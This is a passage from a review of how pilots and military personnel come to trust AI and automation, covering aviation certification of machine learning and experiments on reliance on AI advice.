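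Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that an observer who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again. To conclude from a test of practical length that a system fails once in a billion hours, the observer would have to be nearly convinced of it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini did not think other evidence, such as the quality of the development process and the record of earlier products, could justify such a low failure rate either.

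A pilot's own experience is even weaker evidence. A full career of 20,000 hours without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 6,700 hours. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times worse than the standard. About 98 percent of pilots who flew with it for 20,000 hours would never see it fail, so they couldn't tell it from a system that met the standard. Pilots can learn from experience how much to trust a system when its errors are frequent, such as false warnings, but not when they are this rare. A regulator has more evidence because it collects reports from the whole fleet. If the fleet flies three million hours a year, the regulator would expect about three such failures in the first year, though people may have died by then.

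The pilot's trust must therefore rest mainly on certification. In Lee and See's terms, it depends on process and purpose, because the pilot cannot observe enough of the performance. Certifiers have not measured one-in-a-billion reliability for conventional software either. They assign each component a design assurance level based on how much harm its failure could do, and require more rigorous design, review and testing at higher levels, so the pilot relies on people having done that work carefully.

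### How EASA and the FAA assess AI

Machine learning disrupts this method. With conventional software, engineers break down an aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system and then for each piece of code, and they can explain every step. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) points out that nobody can do this for the thousands of numerical weights in a trained neural network. Certifiers also normally check whether the tests exercised all of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that every neuron in a network is active to some degree on every input. This makes the check useless, because a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage.

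The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with learning assurance, which extends the checks to the data and the training. A manufacturer must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that its data represent them, and test the trained model on separate data. It must also estimate how well performance will carry over to new inputs and record how it produced each version. EASA also expects explanations that pilots can use and recorded data for accident investigators.

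In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described four broad levels of AI, which differ in what they leave to people.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Assists with information, analysis or decisions | Makes the decision |
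| 2 | Takes automatic decisions or actions in cooperation with a person | Oversees it |
| 3 | Carries out automated operations | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, which run from A, the most demanding, to E. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA would at first accept machine learning only in components at levels C to E, which excludes those whose failure would be catastrophic (A) or hazardous (B). The system also had to learn from labelled examples before delivery. EASA set these limits because operating experience and accepted assurance methods were lacking. Larger test sets alone would not solve the problem, because a million independent test cases without an error show only that the error rate is probably below three in a million.

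EASA also links the amount of evidence to how much people will rely on a system. It says a tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but does need it if they rely on the output in safety-related work without that check. A crew that gradually stops checking may therefore be relying on a tool more heavily than anyone tested it for. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells regulators to ask whether that person can realistically perform the expected role when something goes wrong.

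The European rules are unfinished. In November 2025 EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules a decision for 2027. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular parts of aviation, and the rules for some areas are not due until 2028. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance on Level 3, which includes operations where the human user is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

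The FAA started from individual projects instead. A company that wants to put AI in an aircraft agrees with the FAA on the evidence needed for that use, and the FAA hopes to draw general standards from these cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude, using a small neural network in place of a calculation that needed much more computing power. Collins chose the tool because a mistake would do little harm. The pilot decides whether to change altitude, and the tool has assurance level D, the second lowest. The company submitted the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing that the tool met the rules. This experience is useful, but the same method may not be enough for software that flies the aircraft.

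The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Every new version of a learned system has to go through safety assurance. The FAA treats learning systems as a subject for research, so for now its approach largely avoids the systems for which the responsibility-gap argument is strongest.

The FAA also tells developers to treat AI as a computer, not a colleague. It says AI "is not accountable for anything" and that the designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. As automation takes over tasks from people, the FAA expects responsibility to shift from the operator to the designer. This is in tension with the rule that the pilot in command is responsible for the operation of the aircraft. The two are compatible if the designer is responsible for whether the system meets its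 requirements and the pilot for how the crew uses it, but an accident may involve both kinds of failure.

In 2024 the FAA thought common methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, given focused research. The industry standard that should support those methods is late. In August 2025 the two standards bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Until regulators accept methods for certifying the most critical functions, pilots have no such certification to base their trust on.

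### What military testing adds

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires engineers to verify and validate an autonomous weapon's hardware and software, and requires realistic testing during development and under operational conditions. The tests must give reason to expect the weapon to work as intended against an enemy who adapts to it. After the software changes, testers must check that it still behaves safely. The directive calls for a weapon robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences but sets no maximum failure rate, so the officials who approve a weapon must judge how much evidence is enough.

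Operators often have little test evidence, because missiles are expensive and each live firing uses one up. Twenty firings without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14 percent. Simulation can supply thousands more trials, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the sensors, the weather and the enemy.

An enemy also makes the statistics less reliable. The 3/n rule assumes that test conditions resemble those in service, but an opponent, unlike birds or thunderstorms, can learn which decoys fool a radar and use them again. The most useful figures for a commander are therefore not overall scores but the detection and false-alarm rates in conditions like the ones ahead, for the software version now on board. A commander who also estimates what share of contacts will be hostile can work out how often an alarm will be right.

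### The cost of waiting for better evidence

Demanding strong evidence can itself cause deaths if it delays a safer system. Suppose human crews have a fatal accident once in 100,000 flight hours and a new system would have one in 200,000. At a million flight hours a year, crews would have ten fatal accidents and the system five, so each year of delay would lead to five more fatal accidents. Automatic ground-collision avoidance has saved fighter pilots' lives, and it would have saved fewer if the air force had waited for a perfect system.

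In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND used a model to compare allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives over the long run in nearly all of the scenarios. Requiring a machine to be nearly perfect is hard to justify if people are dying from the human errors it would prevent.

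This objection assumes that the machine is safer, but often nobody yet knows whether it is. If human crews have a fatal accident once in 100,000 hours and the new system has flown 10,000 hours without one, its fatal accident rate could still be 30 times theirs. Testers would need about 300,000 hours without a fatal accident to be 95 percent confident that the system was at least as safe as the crews. For the rarest failures, they would again have to rely on how engineers built and checked the system.

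AI must also be compared with the right alternative, which in an airliner is two pilots, warning systems and air traffic control working together. A machine that beats a single pilot at one task may still make the whole flight less safe, for instance if the crew stops checking. EASA's standard is the present level of safety, not perfection, and the agency accepts that some AI will reduce risks that conventional methods cannot. For weapons, the number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. If a new weapon halves the number of civilians killed per strike but commanders launch three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half.

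A fault in shared software can affect every aircraft that meets the same conditions, whereas a tired pilot usually endangers only one. If the average error rate is the same, the expected number of deaths is too, but a month with many deaths is more likely, and an enemy can exploit the fault repeatedly. However, engineers can correct a software fault across the whole fleet, which they cannot do with fatigue.

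Regulators can reduce the downsides of waiting by first allowing AI where its mistakes do little harm. The FAA favours starting with experimental aircraft, small drones and less critical functions. Developers can also run a system silently beside a human crew and compare its choices with theirs. This would reveal frequent errors within months at little risk, but not how the crew would behave once they relied on the system.

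## Simulator experiments on whether pilots rely on automation in proportion to its reliability

In a simulator, researchers can set how often a system fails and observe how pilots respond, knowing the right answer in every case. They also need a standard for how much pilots should rely on the system. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) uses one that Okamura and Yamada proposed in 2020. Let A be the chance that the system succeeds at a task, M the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and T the pilot's estimate of A. The pilot trusts the system too much if T > M > A, and too little if T < M < A.

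By this standard, misjudging a system's reliability does no harm if the pilot still makes the right choice. A pilot who succeeds 60 percent of the time manually should hand the task over whether the system succeeds 70 or 90 percent of the time. The difference matters only to a pilot whose own success rate is between 70 and 90 percent. The standard does not cover how closely the pilot should watch the system afterwards, which the older experiments studied.

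### Watching reliable automation less

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed simulator experiments on reliance on automation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). In the best known, from 1993, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the missed faults than the others. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught faults very efficiently whatever the automation's reliability. Other experiments in the review found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this complacency arises when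 other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that watching a reliable system less may be a sensible use of attention. If one instrument fails every few minutes and another once a year, a pilot who watches both equally is neglecting the first. They argued that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the pilot looked less often than the best strategy requires, and few of the early experiments worked out what that strategy was.

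The same ambiguity affects recent work. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once: they answered warning lights, tuned radios as instructed, kept a drifting circle on a target and balanced fuel tanks. Software estimated their workload and, when the estimate crossed a threshold, either suggested automating a task or took the task over without asking, depending on the session.

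When the aviators had the choice, they spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. The researchers interpret this as greater and better calibrated trust, though in the 1993 experiment the same behaviour would have looked like complacency. The automation's target scores stayed at 80 percent on three tasks and 85 percent on the fourth, so the experiment could not show whether monitoring changed with reliability. There is some evidence that looking less did no harm. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals to ask what was going on, and the aviators understood the situation better in the sessions where they had the choice. Their questionnaire ratings of the automation hardly differed between the two arrangements, so ratings alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

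### When reliability changes from 70 to 90 percent

Ranes and colleagues, at the same laboratory, did vary reliability. Their 17 aviators worked on a similar set of four tasks in four trials of about five minutes each. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two. The aviators could automate any task whenever they liked, and saw a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. They used the automation about equally at both levels.

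That may have been a reasonable choice, though it looks like a failure of calibration. An aviator doing four tasks at once might score below 70 percent on some of them manually, and by Okamura and Yamada's standard should then have used either version of the automation. Scores rose by about one point for every additional 10 percent of the time that the automation was on. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators regarded both versions as good enough. Ruling out over-reliance would require comparing each aviator's manual score on each task with the automation's.

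The aviators may also have been unable to tell the two versions apart. Over ten separate attempts, a system that is right 70 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of getting at least eight right, which is about the score one would expect from the better system. Five minutes of work on four tasks may not give an aviator much more evidence than those ten attempts would.

The type of task and the workload did predict use. Across the 68 trials, aviators chose to automate the fuel task in 59 and the tracking task in 51, but the radios in only 25 and the warning lights in 24. The first two need continuous attention, while the others need only occasional responses. High workload made aviators more likely to follow a prompt. Using the automation did not make the work feel easier, which the researchers attribute to the aviators' continued monitoring of it. Relying on automation according to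 task type and workload is a sensible way to manage effort, but it could lead to too much reliance if the automation did a continuous task badly.

Feedback might help people notice poor reliability, though it may not be enough. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested non-pilots with chatbots that gave consistently unhelpful advice. In final trials without feedback, the advice changed people's answers 89 percent of the time when they had started with low confidence and 44 percent when they had started with high confidence. Reliance fell to about chance, 21 percent, only among people who were already very confident and also learned that the advice had been wrong. A pilot can see a fuel tank run low, so poor automation of fuel management is easier to notice than bad advice about a question whose answer the pilot never learns.

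### Showing pilots how confident the aid is

A pilot who knows only an aid's overall reliability cannot tell which of its recommendations to doubt. Suppose an aid is right 95 percent of the time in half of its cases and 45 percent of the time in the other half, which averages to 70 percent. A pilot who knows only that average and always follows the aid will be right 70 percent of the time. If a display shows which half each case belongs to, the pilot can follow the aid in the better half and use their own judgement in the other. If that judgement is right in 60 percent of those cases, the pilot will be right in 77.5 percent of all cases.

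Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested this idea in 2001 with experiments on in-flight icing. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall, but they call for largely opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis can make matters worse. The experiments compared a status display, which showed where the ice was, with a command display, which showed what to do about it. Pilots did better with either aid than without one when it was accurate, but worse when it was wrong, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

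McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of a decision aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current performance. The pilots with this display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. When their first response to icing was not working, they were also more likely to reverse it.

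This is the best evidence in these experiments that an aid can help pilots tell good advice from bad, because just following it more or less often would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other. The more precise estimates of accuracy also match what the pilots did, which is unusual in this literature. The result depends on a confidence figure that falls when the aid is likely to be wrong, but modern neural networks can assign very high confidence to wrong answers.

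Later research has generally supported such displays, mostly outside the cockpit. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* surveys several studies in which they helped, but one of its examples found only that people relied more on a mobile device that showed its reliability, which is an improvement only if they had relied on it too little before. The survey also cites evidence from Okamura and Yamada that a warning shown only when the user's trust seems wrong may work better than a permanent display.

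*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested a tool that estimated the chance of hazardous weather along a flight path. Users gave their own probability estimates, which were scored by their average squared distance from what happened (1 if the hazard occurred, 0 if it did not). The most accurate version of the tool cut this error by 41 percent compared with no tool, while a version with accuracy closer to that of present weather forecasts cut it by only 7 percent. Even with the most accurate version, users' estimates were much less well calibrated than the tool's, so some of its information did not reach their decisions. The researchers called for similar tests with pilots.

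A dogfight leaves much less time to read a probability. Taylor's team built a virtual-reality cockpit in which an autopilot flies the fight and the pilot can take over at any time. One display estimated the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and another showed whether the aircraft was on the offensive or the defensive. Pilots found the second display useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to estimate, and the estimate would be useful only if it were reliable. The autopilot also revised its assessment several times a second, so the designers had to slow the displays enough for a person to follow.

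### Explaining a recommendation

Explanations might give pilots another way to detect bad advice, if the reasons for a wrong recommendation look worse than the reasons for a right one. Or they might only make all advice more persuasive. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested a NASA planner that recommended where to land when an aircraft could not reach its destination. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators, and each diverted 36 aircraft under time pressure. In a third of the cases, the planner gave only its recommended airport and runway, with basic details. In another third, it added the chance of landing there on the first attempt, and in the rest it gave both that chance and its reasons.

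The more explanation pilots received, the higher they rated their trust in the planner and the less they checked its recommendations. With no explanation, they looked up the weather or the approach charts behind more than 60 percent of the recommendations. When they were given the landing probability, with or without the reasons, they did so for 28 to 44 percent. The paper's abstract says that pilots' final decisions also agreed with the planner more often, but agreement was already high, and the statistical test found no significant effect of explanation on it.

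The probability did affect how much pilots checked. They looked at alternative airports in about 38 percent of cases when the risk shown was low and in more than three-quarters when it was high, compared with 74 percent when they had no explanation. Adding the reasons made almost no difference. The recommended runway was always the best one the planner could find, even when the risk was high, but some pilots may have taken a dangerous situation as a sign of a poor recommendation. Because there were no bad diversions by the planner's own calculations, the experiment could not test whether explanations help pilots catch them. If there had been any, pilots who checked less might have missed more of them.

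The Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues also tested an explanation panel, which showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in. With the panel displayed, the aviators handled the four tasks less efficiently, responded less well to warning lights, and were worse at understanding and predicting the state of the tasks. The researchers describe this as higher workload, although the aviators' own workload ratings hardly changed. They had expected the panel to reduce workload and increase trust, but trust did not reliably rise either. The panel took up attention that the aviators needed elsewhere, and because the automation's reliability never varied, it could not have helped them tell good performance from bad.

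Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to review 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. They deliberately included six alerts that the system had got wrong, and its stated confidence did not indicate which ones. One group saw only the system's verdict. A second group also had a dashboard showing which data had led to the verdict and what would have changed it, and a third could get the same evidence by asking a chatbot. The participants had experience with AI but were not recruited as drone pilots, and they reviewed the alerts after the event.

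The published averages give a rough measure of discrimination. Let a be the share of right verdicts that participants accepted and b the share of wrong ones. If they could only accept or reject each verdict, then

14a + 6b = 20 × agreement  and  14a + 6(1 − b) = 20 × accuracy.

Solving these for each group gives the figures below, with d′ and c defined as before.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
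|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement with the system** | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| **Accuracy of final decisions** | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| **Right verdicts accepted (a)** | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| **Wrong verdicts accepted (b)** | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| **Discrimination (d′)** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Tendency to accept or reject (c)** | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

Both kinds of explanation seem to have helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but mostly by leading them to accept more of the right ones. Neither helped people reject wrong verdicts, and those with the chatbot rejected fewer. The chatbot group scored 71 percent, one point more than a participant would have scored by accepting every verdict. If accepting a wrong verdict did much more harm than rejecting a right one, people without any explanation could have been safer than those with the chatbot.

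The dashboard did worse on another of the study's measures. When participants had at first disagreed with a wrong verdict, they kept to their view 57 percent of the time without explanations, 29 percent with the dashboard and 11 percent with the chatbot. The dashboard's result is hard to reconcile with its unchanged 70 percent in the table. This measure is also noisier, because each person could contribute at most six such cases and perhaps none. The chatbot did worse than the dashboard on both measures, but the published tests compare all three groups together and do not establish a difference between those two. Trust ratings did not reflect these results, at 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot.

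### Directing a fighter pilot's attention

If pilots' main problem is looking at the wrong thing, a system could tell them where to look. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested this idea at the University of Iowa. They had in mind a future in which an autopilot manoeuvres a fighter aircraft while the pilot manages the rest of the fight. Participants did combat tasks with and without a system for calibrating their attention, during live aerial manoeuvres in which autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system on, performance and trust rose and workload fell.

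Better performance with less effort is a benefit, but higher trust is harder to interpret, because it improves calibration only if the pilots had trusted the autopilot too little. To test calibration, researchers would have to make the autopilot less reliable in some fights and see whether the pilots watched it more closely and trusted it less. The Iowa work has been moving towards such a test. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022) used nine evaluation pilots to study whether trust could be measured objectively and in real time during a dogfight. Researchers would still have to compare such a measure with the autopilot's actual reliability at each moment.

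### One faulty drone among four

A pilot who commands several drones has to decide how much a fault in one should lower their trust in the others. In a 2009 study by Keller and Rice, errors by unreliable parts of a system lowered trust in reliable parts. Researchers from the US Air Force and two contractors tested whether this "pull-down effect" occurs in fighter pilots, as Mator and Piper describe in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. Each pilot flew six missions in a cockpit simulator with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before a controller told them about it over the headset. At the end of each mission, they chose one drone to attack an important target. This choice served as a behavioural measure of trust alongside their ratings.

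The researchers planned for 16 pilots, and 13 took part. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the faulty drone did not significantly lower trust in the others, and that pilots found it more mentally demanding to deal with than the reliable ones. Some missions used two types of drone with different names and suggested capabilities, to see whether this helped pilots tell them apart, but it affected neither the pilots' attitudes nor their behaviour. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, warned that the sample was small and that others need to replicate the result. With 13 pilots, a simple before-and-after comparison has less than an 80 percent chance of detecting a change smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in trust in the other drones.

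It is also unclear whether pilots should keep their trust in the other drones. One drone's lag is weak evidence about the rest if it comes from a damaged engine, but it may be strong evidence if all four run the same software. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the software has a fault, and that any given drone would lag in half of its missions with faulty software and in 5 percent with sound software. After seeing one drone lag, the pilot should raise the chance of a software fault to about 53 percent and trust the other three less. Trusting each drone separately is therefore well calibrated when faults are independent but badly calibrated when they are shared. A pilot would need to know the cause of the lag to decide whether to judge the drones separately.

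### Frequent failures and no real danger

The automation in these experiments failed far more often than a regulator would allow. It failed 10 to 30 percent of the time in the Army studies, the drone security system was wrong on six of 20 alerts, and a drone lagged in four of six missions. Participants had good reason to expect another error within minutes. If people watch automation less as it becomes more reliable, these experiments probably overstate how well pilots would catch a failure that happens once in a career.

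When researchers stage an unexpected failure, each pilot supplies only one useful observation, because pilots are on guard after the first surprise. If 12 of 17 pilots caught the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 87 percent. Measuring it to within about five percentage points would take over 300 pilots, more than ten times as many as took part in any of the experiments with pilots described here.

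The lack of danger in a simulator may also change how readily pilots follow advice. They may accept advice that they would check if they had passengers on board, or check advice that they would have no time to check in combat. Experimenters can raise the stakes a little, for example by telling pilots that they will have to justify their decisions, but the experiments are still a better guide to whether a display lets pilots tell good advice from bad than to how much evidence pilots would demand before acting on it. A pilot who cannot find the information on a screen in a simulator is unlikely to find it in a real emergency.

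## Experiments on how cadets and soldiers use AI advice about force

The pilots in the simulators mostly supervised automation that did a task for them. Soldiers deciding whether to fire, like the officer on the warship, are more likely to get a recommendation that they must accept or reject. The experiments most similar to this decision used cadets, who have some military training but rarely any combat experience.

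### Identifying aircraft at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were no older than 25 and had attended university, so they resembled the cadets in age and education.

Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the source either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at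 random under both descriptions.

The main comparison covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against features they could see.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier rounds with AI advice** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Followed wrong advice** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Counted as rejecting right advice** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The paper also estimates the chance of following wrong advice after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. These estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, about twice the unadjusted 3.9 and 9.0 percent of all rounds. They are higher because they count only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, about half the total. Counting only those rounds without the adjustment gives about 7.8 and 18.0 percent, so the adjustment itself changes very little. The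 higher figures are the better guide to what happens when an AI system makes a mistake.

Across all ten rounds, cadets changed their answers about half as often as civilians. Cadets changed them in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still being tested, while the rates for civilians were nearly the same (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group. The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high as its text does, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves.

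Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system would be sensible outside the experiment, but here it could not make the cadets more accurate, because the well-tested source was wrong just as often. The cadets adjusted to what they had been told about the system, which helps only if what they were told is true.

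### Counting rejections of right advice

The two groups' rejection rates were nearly identical, so Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The counts do not support this conclusion, because they seem to include people who already agreed with the advice.

The AI's advice should have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. Cadets answered 77 percent of the practice rounds correctly. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they already agreed with the correct advice in about 199 of the 258, which left about 59 chances to reject it, but the paper reports 229 rejections. By the same estimate, the civilians, who were right in 52 percent of practice rounds, would have had about 382 chances to reject correct advice, but the paper reports 718 rejections.

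Excluding rounds in which people probably agreed with the advice from the start, cadets rejected it in about 30 of 59 cases (51 percent) and civilians in about 304 of 382 (80 percent). Cadets may have been better than civilians both at accepting right advice and at resisting wrong advice. This estimate is fragile. If time pressure cut the cadets' accuracy to 65 percent, their rejection rate would be 68 percent. By the same arithmetic, civilians would have switched to right advice only about 78 times but to wrong advice 143 times, which is hard to explain. A firm comparison would need the rejection rate among people who at first disagreed with the advice.

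Even when participants did reject the AI's advice, they may not have done so because they distrusted algorithms. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and cadets were about as reluctant to change theirs for a human analyst as for an AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that participants' confidence in their first answers could produce the same result.

### More switching among people who know a little about AI

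The task came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The 702 civilians are a subset of that sample. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to avoid its advice, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. They based this prediction on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

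The results broadly followed this curve. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. The study measured background with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience.

Half the advice was right and some switches corrected mistakes, so switching is not the same as automation bias. The share of AI-prompted switches that were improvements is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose with background in AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent, which suggests that those with more background were better at telling right advice from wrong. But few respondents were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly. People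 who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in ways that make them better at the task.

### Whether training explains the cadets' results

Defense One (2026) presented the West Point study as reassuring evidence that cadets can be trained to be more sceptical of AI. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. All West Point cadets receive military training and some instruction in AI, so the experiment had no untrained cadets for comparison.

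Skill at the task could produce a similar gap. Suppose a participant is right with probability M, the adviser is right with probability A, and their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, the chance that the participant is right when they disagree is

M(1 − A) / [M(1 − A) + (1 − M)A],

which is above one half only if M is greater than A. If everyone believes that the AI is right 70 percent of the time, a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time should keep the original answer, which has a 59 percent chance of being right. A civilian who is right 52 percent of the time should switch, because the original answer has only a 32 percent chance. The two would behave differently while holding exactly the same opinion of the AI.

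The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores and still finds a gap. In the nine-country survey, people who got all five practice rounds wrong later switched after AI advice just over 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got all five right. At that rate, the cadets' better practice scores would lower switching by only about two percentage points. But five rounds are a poor measure of skill. Someone whose true accuracy is 77 percent has about a one-in-three chance of getting three or fewer right, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the effect of skill. Skill probably explains some of the gap, though it is unclear how much.

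Skill may also explain why cadets paid attention to whether an AI had been tested. In the nine-country survey, people with perfect practice scores switched about 20 percent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 percent for one still being tested. People with low scores hardly distinguished between the two AIs. So the pattern that Kahn and colleagues link to West Point's teaching also appeared among civilians who were good at the task.

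Some evidence suggests that lessons about AI are not the explanation. Cadets scored much higher than civilians on background in AI, averaging 0.41 versus 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. But once the analysis accounted for which group people belonged to, this score did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, better-informed people within each group should have done better too. General training in decision-making and West Point's selection of applicants could still have helped.

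The groups also differed in ways that had nothing to do with training. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course who received a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, so those who took part may have been more conscientious than the rest. The civilians did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and three years of using chatbots and seeing their mistakes could have changed people's willingness to accept AI advice. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, but that is true only of the participants' first answers, not of their response to the advice. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could randomly choose which cadets take a course on AI first and test everyone before the rest take it.

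The experiment also measured only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants could not revise their answers when no advice came, so the experiment could not show whether cadets would overlook an enemy aircraft because an AI system had raised no alarm.

### Shoot-or-hold decisions with AI labels

Participants in the West Point task only had to identify which side an aircraft belonged to. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to decide whether to shoot someone. Each participant played a gunner who operated a remote weapon to protect colleagues 500 metres away, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

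Participants watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, and used a mouse to aim and shoot. In half of the clips, a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The correct decision was to shoot if the person had a weapon and hold fire otherwise. Some clips had text labels like those produced by vision AI, software that detects and names objects in video. Some of the labels were wrong.

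The labels made no significant difference for the 54 participants who saw clear footage. The researchers thought the clips might have been too easy, so they tested another 27 people on darkened, blurred footage. The labels again made no significant difference.

| Correct decisions | Right label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear footage** | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| **Blurred footage** | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |

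These results do not rule out a moderate effect. The difference in decisions between right and wrong labels has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points for the clear footage, with about 216 decisions per label, and 12 points for the blurred footage, with about 108. If labels had misled these cadets as often as wrong AI advice misled those at West Point, the experiment could easily have missed the effect. An earlier pilot study by the same team suggested that labels did influence decisions.

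In a separate article, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that participants ignored the labels because the briefing had warned them that some would be wrong, and because people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. Many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, which was reasonable given how many labels were wrong. The same reaction to a system that is right 99 times in 100 would waste most of its value, and Dobos and colleagues warn that under-reliance may also be a problem.

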